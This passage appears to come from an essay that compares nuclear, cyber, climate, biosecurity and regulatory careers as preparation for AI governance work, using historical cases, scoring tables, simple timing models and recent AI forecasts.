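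But security researchers use much of the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the program to the browser's maker, who may be in another country. The program gets past the same protections that spyware does. Security researchers regularly send working attacks abroad to make products safer, while arms makers rarely need to send working weapons abroad for that purpose. The definition also left out some real attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that many flaws can be exploited without running any outside instructions.

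The problem became obvious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the control. It included commercial products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak points. Researchers might also have needed a licence to show an attack method to a foreign colleague. The department received almost 300 comments, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2021). Many commenters said that the rule covered more than the government intended, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business and could cripple research.

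The United States dropped the proposal and asked the other members to change the original text. It added security specialists to its delegation, but at the end of 2016 they still refused. In December 2017 the members agreed to narrower wording. The control now applies to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and it exempts technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, eight years after the original decision. The rule lets companies export these tools to most countries without a licence, but it restricts sales to many government buyers and sales by anyone who knows that the buyer plans to break into systems without permission.

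Export-control officials made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when they tried to restrict strong encryption, the scrambling of data that now protects online shopping. They later gave up most of the restrictions. Ruohonen and Kimppa conclude that in both cases the governments seem to have brought in too few experts on the subject when they drafted the rules.

Supporters of the 2013 control have a reasonable defence. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, compared the wording with documentation for existing products and concluded that it covered only surveillance technologies. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who helped draft the control never meant it to catch legitimate research. A participant in the American talks wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the control into national law. Much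 of the trouble may therefore have come from the broad American version. But researchers have to follow a rule as written, whatever its drafters intended.

The control has also had results. In 2017, European Union governments approved 16 export licences for intrusion-software systems and refused 13, according to Bromley and Maletta's *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025). They warn that the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which products were involved, since some may have been advanced testing tools. Licensing law also allowed German prosecutors to charge four executives of FinFisher, a spyware company, in May 2023 with selling surveillance software outside the European Union without the required licences (ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023)). One deal, with Turkish intelligence, was worth more than €5 million, according to the German broadcaster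 DW.

Governments still use export controls on commercial hacking tools, but now alongside other measures. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, list 27 states that have endorsed a voluntary code committing them to use these controls. The code also treats sanctions as necessary, along with standards for governments' own use of the tools. Export-control officials' training was useful because the work required knowledge of licensing. But the officials also needed a security researcher's advice in 2013, and they got it only after the rule had caused problems.

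### Three models for a climate treaty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. In their 2007 paper *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner argue that the protocol was bound to fail because negotiators had put it together from treaties and policies that suited other problems.

| Model | What Kyoto took from it | Why climate change was different |
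|---|---|---|
| The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987 | A general convention, then a protocol with targets and dates, and a scientific panel | Emissions come from the energy supply of whole economies, not from one group of chemicals |
| The US market in sulphur dioxide permits | Trading, so that cuts happen where they are cheapest | No government can create and police a market for the whole world |
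| START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on nuclear warheads | Habits of summit bargaining and worst-case planning | Governments own their warheads but have little direct control over who burns fuel |

Prins and Rayner call the earlier problems "tame", meaning complicated but with a clear end point, such as a certain number of warheads or a halt to production of a chemical. They call climate change "wicked", meaning that people can't agree on a definition of the problem, and nobody can say when they understand it well enough to stop studying it.

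The claim about START is the most relevant to training, because Prins and Rayner say that its influence came through people's careers. Al Gore, the US vice-president when governments negotiated Kyoto, had been as well known in the Senate for national security as for the environment. Leon Fuerth, his main security adviser, later advised him on environmental matters. Many of the senior diplomats at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio had also worked on relations between the superpowers, where arms control seemed to have succeeded. Prins and Rayner admit that this influence is less widely recognised than the other two. These careers show that officials knew arms control well, but not that this experience changed how they designed the climate treaty.

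The Kyoto Protocol's faults are easier to establish. It allowed Russia and Ukraine, for example, to emit as much as they had in 1990, before their Soviet-era industries collapsed. Under such a target, a country whose emissions fell from 100 million tonnes in 1990 to 65 million by 1997 because its factories closed would have 35 million tonnes of allowances to sell, although it had done nothing to protect the climate. The treaty also let rich countries count towards their targets the cuts they paid for in poorer ones. Prins and Rayner say that schemes such as burning HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases from factories, accounted for two-thirds of these payments up to 2012, and they regard many of them as scams. They cite a study suggesting that the 1987 ozone agreement, by phasing out chemicals that also warm the planet, may have done more for the climate than Kyoto would have done with full compliance.

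Kyoto's supporters often blamed the countries that stayed out, especially the United States and Australia. Prins and Rayner acknowledge this in a passage quoted in Mongabay's *Kyoto Protocol is fatally flawed; replacement needed* (2007), but reply that the treaty was failing even in Europe and Japan, which had embraced it. Later evidence is more favorable to Kyoto. The economist Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that countries that took on targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without the treaty. But in 2012 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that although emissions inside these countries fell by a similar amount, the emissions caused by their consumption did not, because they imported more goods. Carbon Commentary, a climate blog, also accused Prins and Rayner of misreporting two of their sources, though neither concerned the earlier treaties on which Kyoto was modeled.

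The economist Scott Barrett argues instead that Kyoto copied too little of the ozone agreement. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he stresses that the ozone agreement gave countries a strong reason to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that didn't. Kyoto copied the targets and dates but had no equally strong penalty for staying out. If Barrett is right, the negotiators needed to know the ozone agreement better, and a specialist who understood why it worked could have helped them.

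The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced negotiated national targets with targets that each country sets for itself. This is close to what Prins and Rayner wanted, since they had called for decisions at the lowest possible level, more spending on new technology and more help adapting to a warmer climate. But they had also advised governments to give up on a universal agreement, and nearly every country joined Paris. The new design did more to solve the problem of participation than that of emissions, which were higher worldwide in 2024 than in 2015.

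### More careful uses of nuclear history

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who worked on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in the Carter administration, took a more cautious approach in his 2011 article *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* He first described how the two subjects differ. Governments control nuclear weapons, for example, while private companies run most of the internet and even small groups can afford some kinds of cyberattack. He then looked mainly for lessons about how governments learn. Early nuclear strategists had almost no experience to test their theories against, and new weapons kept making their plans obsolete. The United States and the Soviet Union took until 1963 to agree on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

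Nye advised rival states to begin with agreements about third parties, as the superpowers had when they cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb. For cyber conflict, this would mean cooperating against criminals and terrorists before trying to limit each other. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, which fits the advice, though nobody has shown that the nuclear precedent led to it. Nye had worked on nuclear policy himself, and that may have helped him see which parts of it depended on the weapons themselves.

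Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. They fall into four problem areas.

| Problem area | What the works draw on | An example of advice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | The race to build the bomb and early plans to control it | Don't put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead, because spies got into the Manhattan Project |
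| International security and strategy | Deterrence and superpower rivalry | Threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it tries to gain a decisive advantage |
| International institutions and agreements | Inspection bodies and arms treaties | Limit the physical inputs, such as chips |
| Safety regulation within a country | Rules and liability laws for nuclear power | Make developers show that certain risks are below a fixed limit |

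Many of these works also list the differences. Besides the critics' objections about AI's wide uses, speed and private owners, they mention that AI is software and that no event has given governments a shared view of its risks, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how two rivals' situations differ, and it can supply warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and a similar plan for AI would probably meet the same response. Knowing that serious officials once proposed something so ambitious also makes it easier to discuss bold options now.

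This reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker argument for a career in the field. An AI specialist can learn about the Baruch Plan from a book in a weekend. The reply also makes it hard for a comparison to fail, because a nuclear method counts as a model if it works for AI and as a warning if it doesn't. Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review can't show whether the same effort in another field would have taught more.

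### Skill or circumstance

A field may succeed more because its problem is easier than because its people are skilled. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have had the advantage of a scarce material to count. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Highly skilled negotiators had failed in 1946, when those conditions didn't exist.

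The absence of nuclear war is even harder to credit to anyone in particular. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signaled that American missiles were incoming, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He showed good judgment, but the outcome also depended on who was on duty that night.

Comparing how the same people performed under different conditions can help separate skill from circumstance. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq were thorough at declared sites but missed the secret programme nearby, so their skill was real but narrower than their reputation. New recruits to arms control may also lack that skill. New START's inspections have ended, so the field's record is better evidence of their teachers' abilities than of their own.

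### Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks

Calling people from one field the best prepared requires comparing them with people from all the others. The usual comparison leaves out regulators of civil aviation, medicines and finance, even though they deal every day with companies that know more about their products than the government does. Hatz finds that researchers on AI safety regulation have recently begun to study all three.

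Aviation's system for reporting incidents shows what such a field can teach. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to tell other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over running the scheme.

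A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude, for instance, can send NASA an account of what happened and why. At least two analysts, often former pilots or controllers, read it and may call for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or the airport. They then remove names and other identifying details, send the pilot a stamped receipt and add the account to a public database. If the FAA later discovers the violation, the receipt can spare the pilot a penalty, provided that the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days and the pilot has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

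Nobody can say how many crashes the scheme has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may only mean that pilots there have become more willing to report. The reports are better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is.

AI governance lacks a widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, so someone who had worked on this scheme would have relevant experience in getting useful details from a nervous person, turning a confused account into a warning and protecting the source. One of the works that Hatz reviews advises AI developers to decide in advance which events they will report, as airlines and nuclear plants do.

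Some of the method would need to change for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who wrote a report. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an account of a strange failure in a very large training run might identify the company, and perhaps the employee. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since the same hazards could endanger them. AI engineers seldom face the danger so directly, and their employers may treat the details as trade secrets.

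Medicines regulators would bring a different lesson, that testing before release misses rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including no such injury. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale. AI testers have the same problem when a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations goes to millions of users.

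Bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, much as some AI companies now admit outside evaluators. They also know that examiners can become too deferential to the banks they supervise, as a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found had happened with its own examiners after the 2008 financial crisis.

Skills from aviation regulation suit the oversight of companies that mostly cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on aviation reporting and the monitoring of medicines and bank transactions to suggest how governments could oversee AI models in use. Of 20 possible measures, 15 rely on technology that companies already use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A former aviation regulator would therefore be a strong candidate for auditing AI developers but a weak one for checking a rival government, a job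 that better suits a nuclear inspector.

### How a favoured field keeps its reputation

People tend to use the comparison they think of first. The historian Ernest May criticized American officials for this in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), and the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined it closely in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the 1965 decision to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. The most influential comparison in that decision was the Korean War. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had run the State Department's Far Eastern affairs when that war began. His deputy George Ball wrote a long memorandum explaining how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, but it didn't change the policy. Long experience with one crisis can make officials too quick to assume they understand another that looks similar.

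As a remedy, May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that officials write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the situation, then list how it resembles the earlier case and how it differs. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at an army base in New Jersey from a virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The important difference was that the virus didn't spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme in December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people, because some had developed a rare paralysing illness. Planning for a pandemic was sensible in March, but a list of differences might have prompted officials to ask what evidence would make them stop.

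Experience can also make a new case harder to handle. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Renaming the suits caused little trouble, but changing who led each round hurt experts more than novices, because the experts had built their play around the old rule. Export-control officials may have faced something similar in 2013. They could easily handle a new item on the list, but sharing attack methods across borders to protect people conflicted with the purpose of their system.

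Career advice often comes from people with a stake in the answer. A senior arms-control official may sincerely recommend arms control, but they know only what it taught them and can only guess what ten years in medicines regulation would have taught instead. Organisations also need recruits, and those in a field that has lost funding have a reason to present it as preparation for AI, which attracts more money. People who left the field after a few years are useful to ask because they can say which skills their next employer wanted, though they too have an interest in believing that their early years weren't wasted.

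### Too many fields, too little depth

Someone who worries about choosing the wrong field might try several. Suppose a future problem is equally likely to match any of four fields, and the task distance between any two of them is 0.5, so half of what a person learns in one is useful in another. Gathmann and Schönberg's model then gives these results for eight years of training, measured in years of relevant skill.

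| Plan | If the problem matches a field the person trained in | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years in one field | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Four years in each of two fields | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Two years in each of four fields | 5 | Cannot happen | 5 |

The average is the same for every plan, so in this model spreading the years across fields only reduces the uncertainty. The best plan depends on how much skill an employer requires. If the job needs six years' worth, a person with one field qualifies 25% of the time, a person with two fields 50% of the time, and a person with four fields never. If five years' worth is enough, the person with four fields always qualifies. Real requirements vary, but the IAEA's requirement of at least five years' relevant experience suggests that someone who keeps changing fields would not qualify for many specialist posts.

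The model probably overestimates how much people learn when they change field often, because it assumes that each year teaches as much as the last. Newcomers spend part of their first year in a field learning names, procedures and jargon. People lose less by training broadly when their tasks stay the same and only the subject changes. Someone who spends four years examining airlines' safety evidence and four examining drug companies' evidence gets eight years' practice at finding weaknesses in a company's case.

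## How the ranking changes with the problem and the date

Someone who expects to inspect data centres under a treaty should train differently from someone who expects to respond to attacks. The table scores five kinds of training against the four target problems. Biosecurity has its own row because it teaches different things from the rest of emerging-technology policy. The author assigned the scores by judgement. A 1 means the training would help little more than experience in any other office job, and a 5 means a newcomer with that training would already know much of the work.

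| Training | A. Verified agreement between rivals | B. Testing and auditing AI developers | C. Fast incidents | D. A technology nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 5. Inspection and bargaining over access are the core of the job | 3. Safety cases carry over, but model testing doesn't | 1. Most work follows a schedule | 2. Useful mainly if there is something scarce to count |
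| Cybersecurity | 3. Practice against deception, but little treaty work | 4. Covers security audits and red-teaming | 4. Strong for AI-enabled attacks, weaker for pathogens | 3. Disclosure helps wherever outsiders find faults |
| Climate coordination | 3. Drafting and coalitions, but little practice at catching cheats | 2. Company reporting, but nothing about models | 1. Institutions take years to act | 3. Turns early science into agreements, but slowly |
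| Emerging-technology policy | 3. Chips and customer checks, but little bargaining with a rival | 4. Strong on rules and standards, weaker on testing | 2. Urgent rules, but seldom command of a response | 4. Constant practice with new subjects |
| Biosecurity | 1. The biological weapons treaty has no inspections | 3. Strong only on tests for pathogen risks | 3. Strong for pathogens, weak for AI-enabled attacks | 4. Suits dangers that a small laboratory could create |

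If the four problems matter equally, cybersecurity comes first with an average of 3.5. Emerging-technology policy averages 3.25, nuclear security and biosecurity 2.75 each, and climate coordination 2.25. Someone who doubts that disclosure would help with an unnamed technology might lower cybersecurity's score for that problem from 3 to 2, which would tie it with emerging-technology policy.

The ranking depends more on what a person expects to happen than on a one-point disagreement about a score. If they give the treaty problem more than about 45% of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three problems, nuclear security comes first. If they weight the unnamed technology this way instead, emerging-technology policy comes first at 40%. Climate coordination never comes first, because emerging-technology policy scores at least as well on every problem. Climate coordination could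 still be the best choice for someone who expects a slow harm with many sources, since the single score for all unnamed technologies doesn't distinguish that case.

### Adding up the criteria

To compare two jobs more closely, a person can score each on the six criteria, such as task overlap and access, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. Each criterion gets a weight that reflects its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The total is

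*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₆*s*₆

where *s* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight.

Suppose someone preparing for an AI treaty is choosing between nuclear inspection and export controls, and cares about only two criteria. Inspection scores 5 on task overlap and 3 on access to people who work on AI. Export controls score 3 and 4. Inspection therefore leads by 2 points on task overlap and trails by 1 on access. If task overlap has weight *w* and access has 1 − *w*, inspection's overall lead is

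2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1

This is zero when *w* = 1/3, so two people who agree on all four scores will choose different jobs if one gives task overlap a weight of 30% and the other 40%, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

The scores are uncertain too. If inspection scored 4 on task overlap instead of 5, its lead would be *w* − (1 − *w*), and the tie would move to *w* = 1/2. The right score depends on how much nuclear inspection skill carries over to inspecting computers, which nobody has measured.

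A person can still compare two jobs by trying every weight they consider reasonable. If the same job ranks higher each time, the exact weights don't matter. If the ranking changes, the jobs are about equally good on the available evidence, and the person can choose based on the quality of the manager or the pay.

A weighted sum also treats room to enter as one of six scores, although the other five count only for people who get in. It is better to estimate the chance of getting in and multiply the weighted total of the other five by it. This matters most for plans that require years of preparation for a single post, and less where people can apply for several jobs at once, which takes little effort.

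### Training first or starting now

The date when the target problem will need the skills can reverse a ranking. Suppose there will be one decisive moment, such as the drafting of a treaty, and nobody knows when it will come. A person who enters the target field now is worth 0.5 at that moment, whenever it comes. A person who trains elsewhere for four years is worth 1 if the moment comes after the training ends and 0 if it comes before.

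Let *p* be the chance that the moment comes after year four. The trainee is worth 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the trainee's expected worth is *p*. Training is therefore the better choice if *p* is above 0.5. If the moment has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, then *p* = (1 − *h*)⁴.

| Yearly chance that the moment arrives | Chance that it comes after year four | Better choice |
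|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | Train first |
| 10% | 66% | Train first |
| 16% | 50% | About equal |
| 20% | 41% | Start now |
| 30% | 24% | Start now |

Shorter training can be worthwhile at higher levels of urgency. If a two-year course and a six-year doctorate had the same benefit, the course would break even at a yearly chance of about 29%, and the doctorate at about 11%.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. People who enter the target field now will learn on the job. If that made them worth 0.8 after year four instead of 0.5, training elsewhere would be better only if *p* were above 0.71, and the break-even yearly chance would fall from 16% to about 8%. But trainees are rarely worthless before they finish, and if they could move early and be worth 0.25, the break-even chance would rise to about 24%.

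There may also be several important moments instead of one, and people who work on the early ones may be able to influence the later ones. Some trainees will never move to the target field, because they come to prefer their first field or because recruiters don't recognise their experience. Skills also go out of date if the moment comes decades later. Most of these omissions favour starting now, so the 16% threshold is probably too high for someone who can already get a good job in the target field. It may be about right for someone who can't, since their choice is between training and waiting.

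### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of AI progress from two groups would put a person on opposite sides of that threshold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view as of 10 November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of a standing panel conducted between 20 April and 11 May.

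| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 |
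| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, while the panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The gap between the two sets of forecasts is far too wide for these assumptions and the different definitions to explain fully.

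Some of the gap comes from newer evidence. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The panel had answered six months earlier, and its short-term forecasts already looked slow at the time. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

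The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast first later, then earlier. Its early 2025 scenario had advanced AI arriving in 2027. In February 2026 the project judged that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward one member's median date for AI that replaces software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

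Less than three months later they moved their forecast to 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. They published the November forecast quickly and accept that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but a four-year training plan has to remain useful through many such updates.

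Other close observers agree with the direction of the change but expect a smaller one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

In the payoff-date model, the two main forecasts lead to opposite advice. If the decisive moment coincides with AI's milestones, the panel's 25% chance by 2039 is roughly 2% a year when spread evenly, which makes training first much the better choice. On the November forecast, starting now is much better. Suppose a person gives the two forecasts equal weight, and takes the November forecast to mean a 90% chance that the moment comes within four years and the panel's to mean a 9% chance. The chance that it comes later is then (10% +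 91%) / 2, or about 51%, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

But the decisive moment may come before or after the milestones. AI companies need auditors now, before any milestone has arrived. Rival governments might accept inspections only after an accident, perhaps years after the technology arrives. If AI sped up research in other sciences, a new dangerous technology could appear well before the 2040s, which would bring forward the date for problem D too.

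### Advice for people who expect decisions soon

For people who expect the decisive choices on AI within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress, or a short or part-time master's degree instead of a long law degree or doctorate. It also suggests congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can bring quick promotion. In its February 2026 newsletter, 80,000 Hours also warned about any path with long prerequisites.

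Under the model, this advice is sound because each option shortens the training or moves it into the target field. A Horizon fellow working on AI, for example, learns how agencies bargain while already in a job where they can use that knowledge. For someone who can't win a place, two years in cybersecurity or export controls would be a reasonable second choice, since both fields already include some AI work and two years is shorter than a doctorate.

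The advice dates from before the November forecasts. Someone who takes 2027 seriously has almost no time to train and will be useful mainly through skills they already have. An experienced incident responder, treaty lawyer or auditor could start looking for AI work immediately. A first-year student can do less about 2027 and has more reason to prepare for later dates, when their choices could still make a difference.

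### Which policy tasks AI already does

Faster AI also changes which skills are worth learning. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policymaking into collecting material, interpreting it, combining it and drafting, and describes language models, the systems behind chatbots, as perhaps most capable at drafting. Governments already use them to collect material and to draft.

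Sorting large amounts of text is the clearest success. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a test in which a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government says the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favors the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On a standard measure of agreement that allows a fairer comparison, the tool still did better, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

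Drafting is harder to judge. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write safety regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee recalled that when the presenter asked it for a proposed rule as a demonstration, the result resembled the usual notice but lacked the text that would become law. The department's general counsel wanted drafts in 20 minutes and said "we want good enough". Staff objected that a mistake in a rule on aircraft or gas pipelines could kill people.

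Congress has had similar trouble. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with the office that drafts bills for House members. One former adviser to the office said its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. This is one person's estimate, and it may reflect careless use by congressional staff more than the limits of the models. But the office is short of experienced lawyers to catch such errors. It has 59% more lawyers than it did about six years ago, and their average experience has fallen by 22%.

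Models can also invent content when they advise on a bill. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested a range of models on real Romanian legislative proposals and found that this was a greater danger than consistent political bias. The danger depended on the task and on how well the models' training data covered the subject. An unfamiliar technology in a small country would be a hard case for both reasons.

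The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the UK government's estimates of what new regulations will cost, wrote that AI can check whether an estimate follows the Treasury's method but can't tell whether its assumptions are defensible in the circumstances. Models have improved considerably since then, so this may already be out of date. In *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the Government Analysis Function expects analysts to spend less time producing content and more designing systems and checking their output.

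A person choosing a field should therefore give less weight to practice in summarising and routine drafting. This lowers the ranking of emerging-technology policy and climate coordination more than that of nuclear inspection, which requires an inspector to be on site and accepted by the host government. Drafting still has some value as training, because the House lawyers who can see what is wrong with a bill learned to do so by writing bills. An early job checking AI drafts under an experienced lawyer might teach the same skill, but only if the lawyer has time to explain the corrections.

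If AI came to outperform experts at nearly every desk task, as Lifland and colleagues think possible before 2028, most subject knowledge would no longer be scarce. People would still have to sign treaties, grant licences and answer to parliaments, which is a reason to give access more weight. In the two-job example, this would push the weight on task overlap below a third and favour export controls.

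### Why a funder needs a mix of backgrounds

A government or foundation that pays to train many people can spread them across several fields and draw on the best-suited person for each problem. If it sent everyone into cybersecurity, which has the highest average in the scored table, its best scores on the four problems would be 3, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.5. If it trained one person each in nuclear security, cybersecurity and emerging-technology policy, its best scores would be 5, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 4.25.

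Having people from different fields work on a problem also helps, because each additional specialist of the same kind adds less than the one before. Suppose a future problem is equally likely to need any one of four fields, and a funder trains four people. If all four train in the same field, there is a 25% chance that all of them are suitable and a 75% chance that none are. If each trains in a different field, exactly one is always suitable. The expected number of suitable experts is one either way. But if the second expert adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much and the fourth a quarter, four suitable experts are worth 2.08 times as much as one. The single-field plan is then worth 0.25 × 2.08, or 0.52 on average, against 1 for the mixed plan.

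The argument for spreading training across fields weakens when a problem needs a team. If a treaty requires three trained inspectors, a funder that trained one person in each of four fields can't supply them. The funder would do better to choose fewer fields, train enough people in each to form a team, and count the specialists whom other funders already support. Cybersecurity, which has thousands of people, needs its help less than nuclear policy, which has lost its largest private funder.

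People who specialise still take a personal risk. If four people each train in a different field and only one field turns out to matter, the other three may have spent years on knowledge that nobody urgently wants, even though spreading out was right for the group. A funder can take on some of this risk by paying for training in less fashionable fields and helping people change fields later. Without that support, sensible people will crowd into whichever field currently looks best, and fewer fields will be covered.

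Hill and colleagues reach similar conclusions for science. They found that researchers lose impact when they move away from their earlier work. They argue for a diverse portfolio of researchers because people adapt slowly to new demands, and diversity makes it more likely that someone already works near the next problem when it appears. They also suggest that an organisation entering a new area may do better to hire people with expertise in it than to retrain its staff.

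Hiring solves the problem for one employer but not for all of them at once, because it moves experts between organisations without adding to their number. If six AI companies need auditors in the same month, most of them can't get the best. Someone has to train experts in advance, but a single employer has little reason to pay to train people a rival may hire. Funders have a stronger reason, because they benefit wherever the experts end up. For a technology with no experts, employers will have to retrain people, and they should begin with those whose current tasks are closest to the new work.

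Choosing younger people for retraining doesn't remove the penalty for changing fields. Xiang and colleagues found that applicants to doctoral programmes face one at admission, before they have built up the expertise, contacts and reputation that established scientists lose when they move. The researchers suggest this may be because applicants lack training in the new field or seem a poor fit. A funder could therefore split its money between newcomers and the specialists who supervise them.

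Funders can also hedge across dates. In the payoff-date model, ten people who start now are worth 5 in total whenever the moment comes. Ten who train first are worth 10 if it comes late and 0 if it comes early. Five of each are worth 7.5 if it comes late and 2.5 if it comes early. When both dates are equally likely, all three plans average 5, but only training everybody first can leave the funder with nothing. The split would average more than 5 if the trainees spent a few weeks each year in an office that works on AI, because they could then help a little even if the moment came before they finished training.
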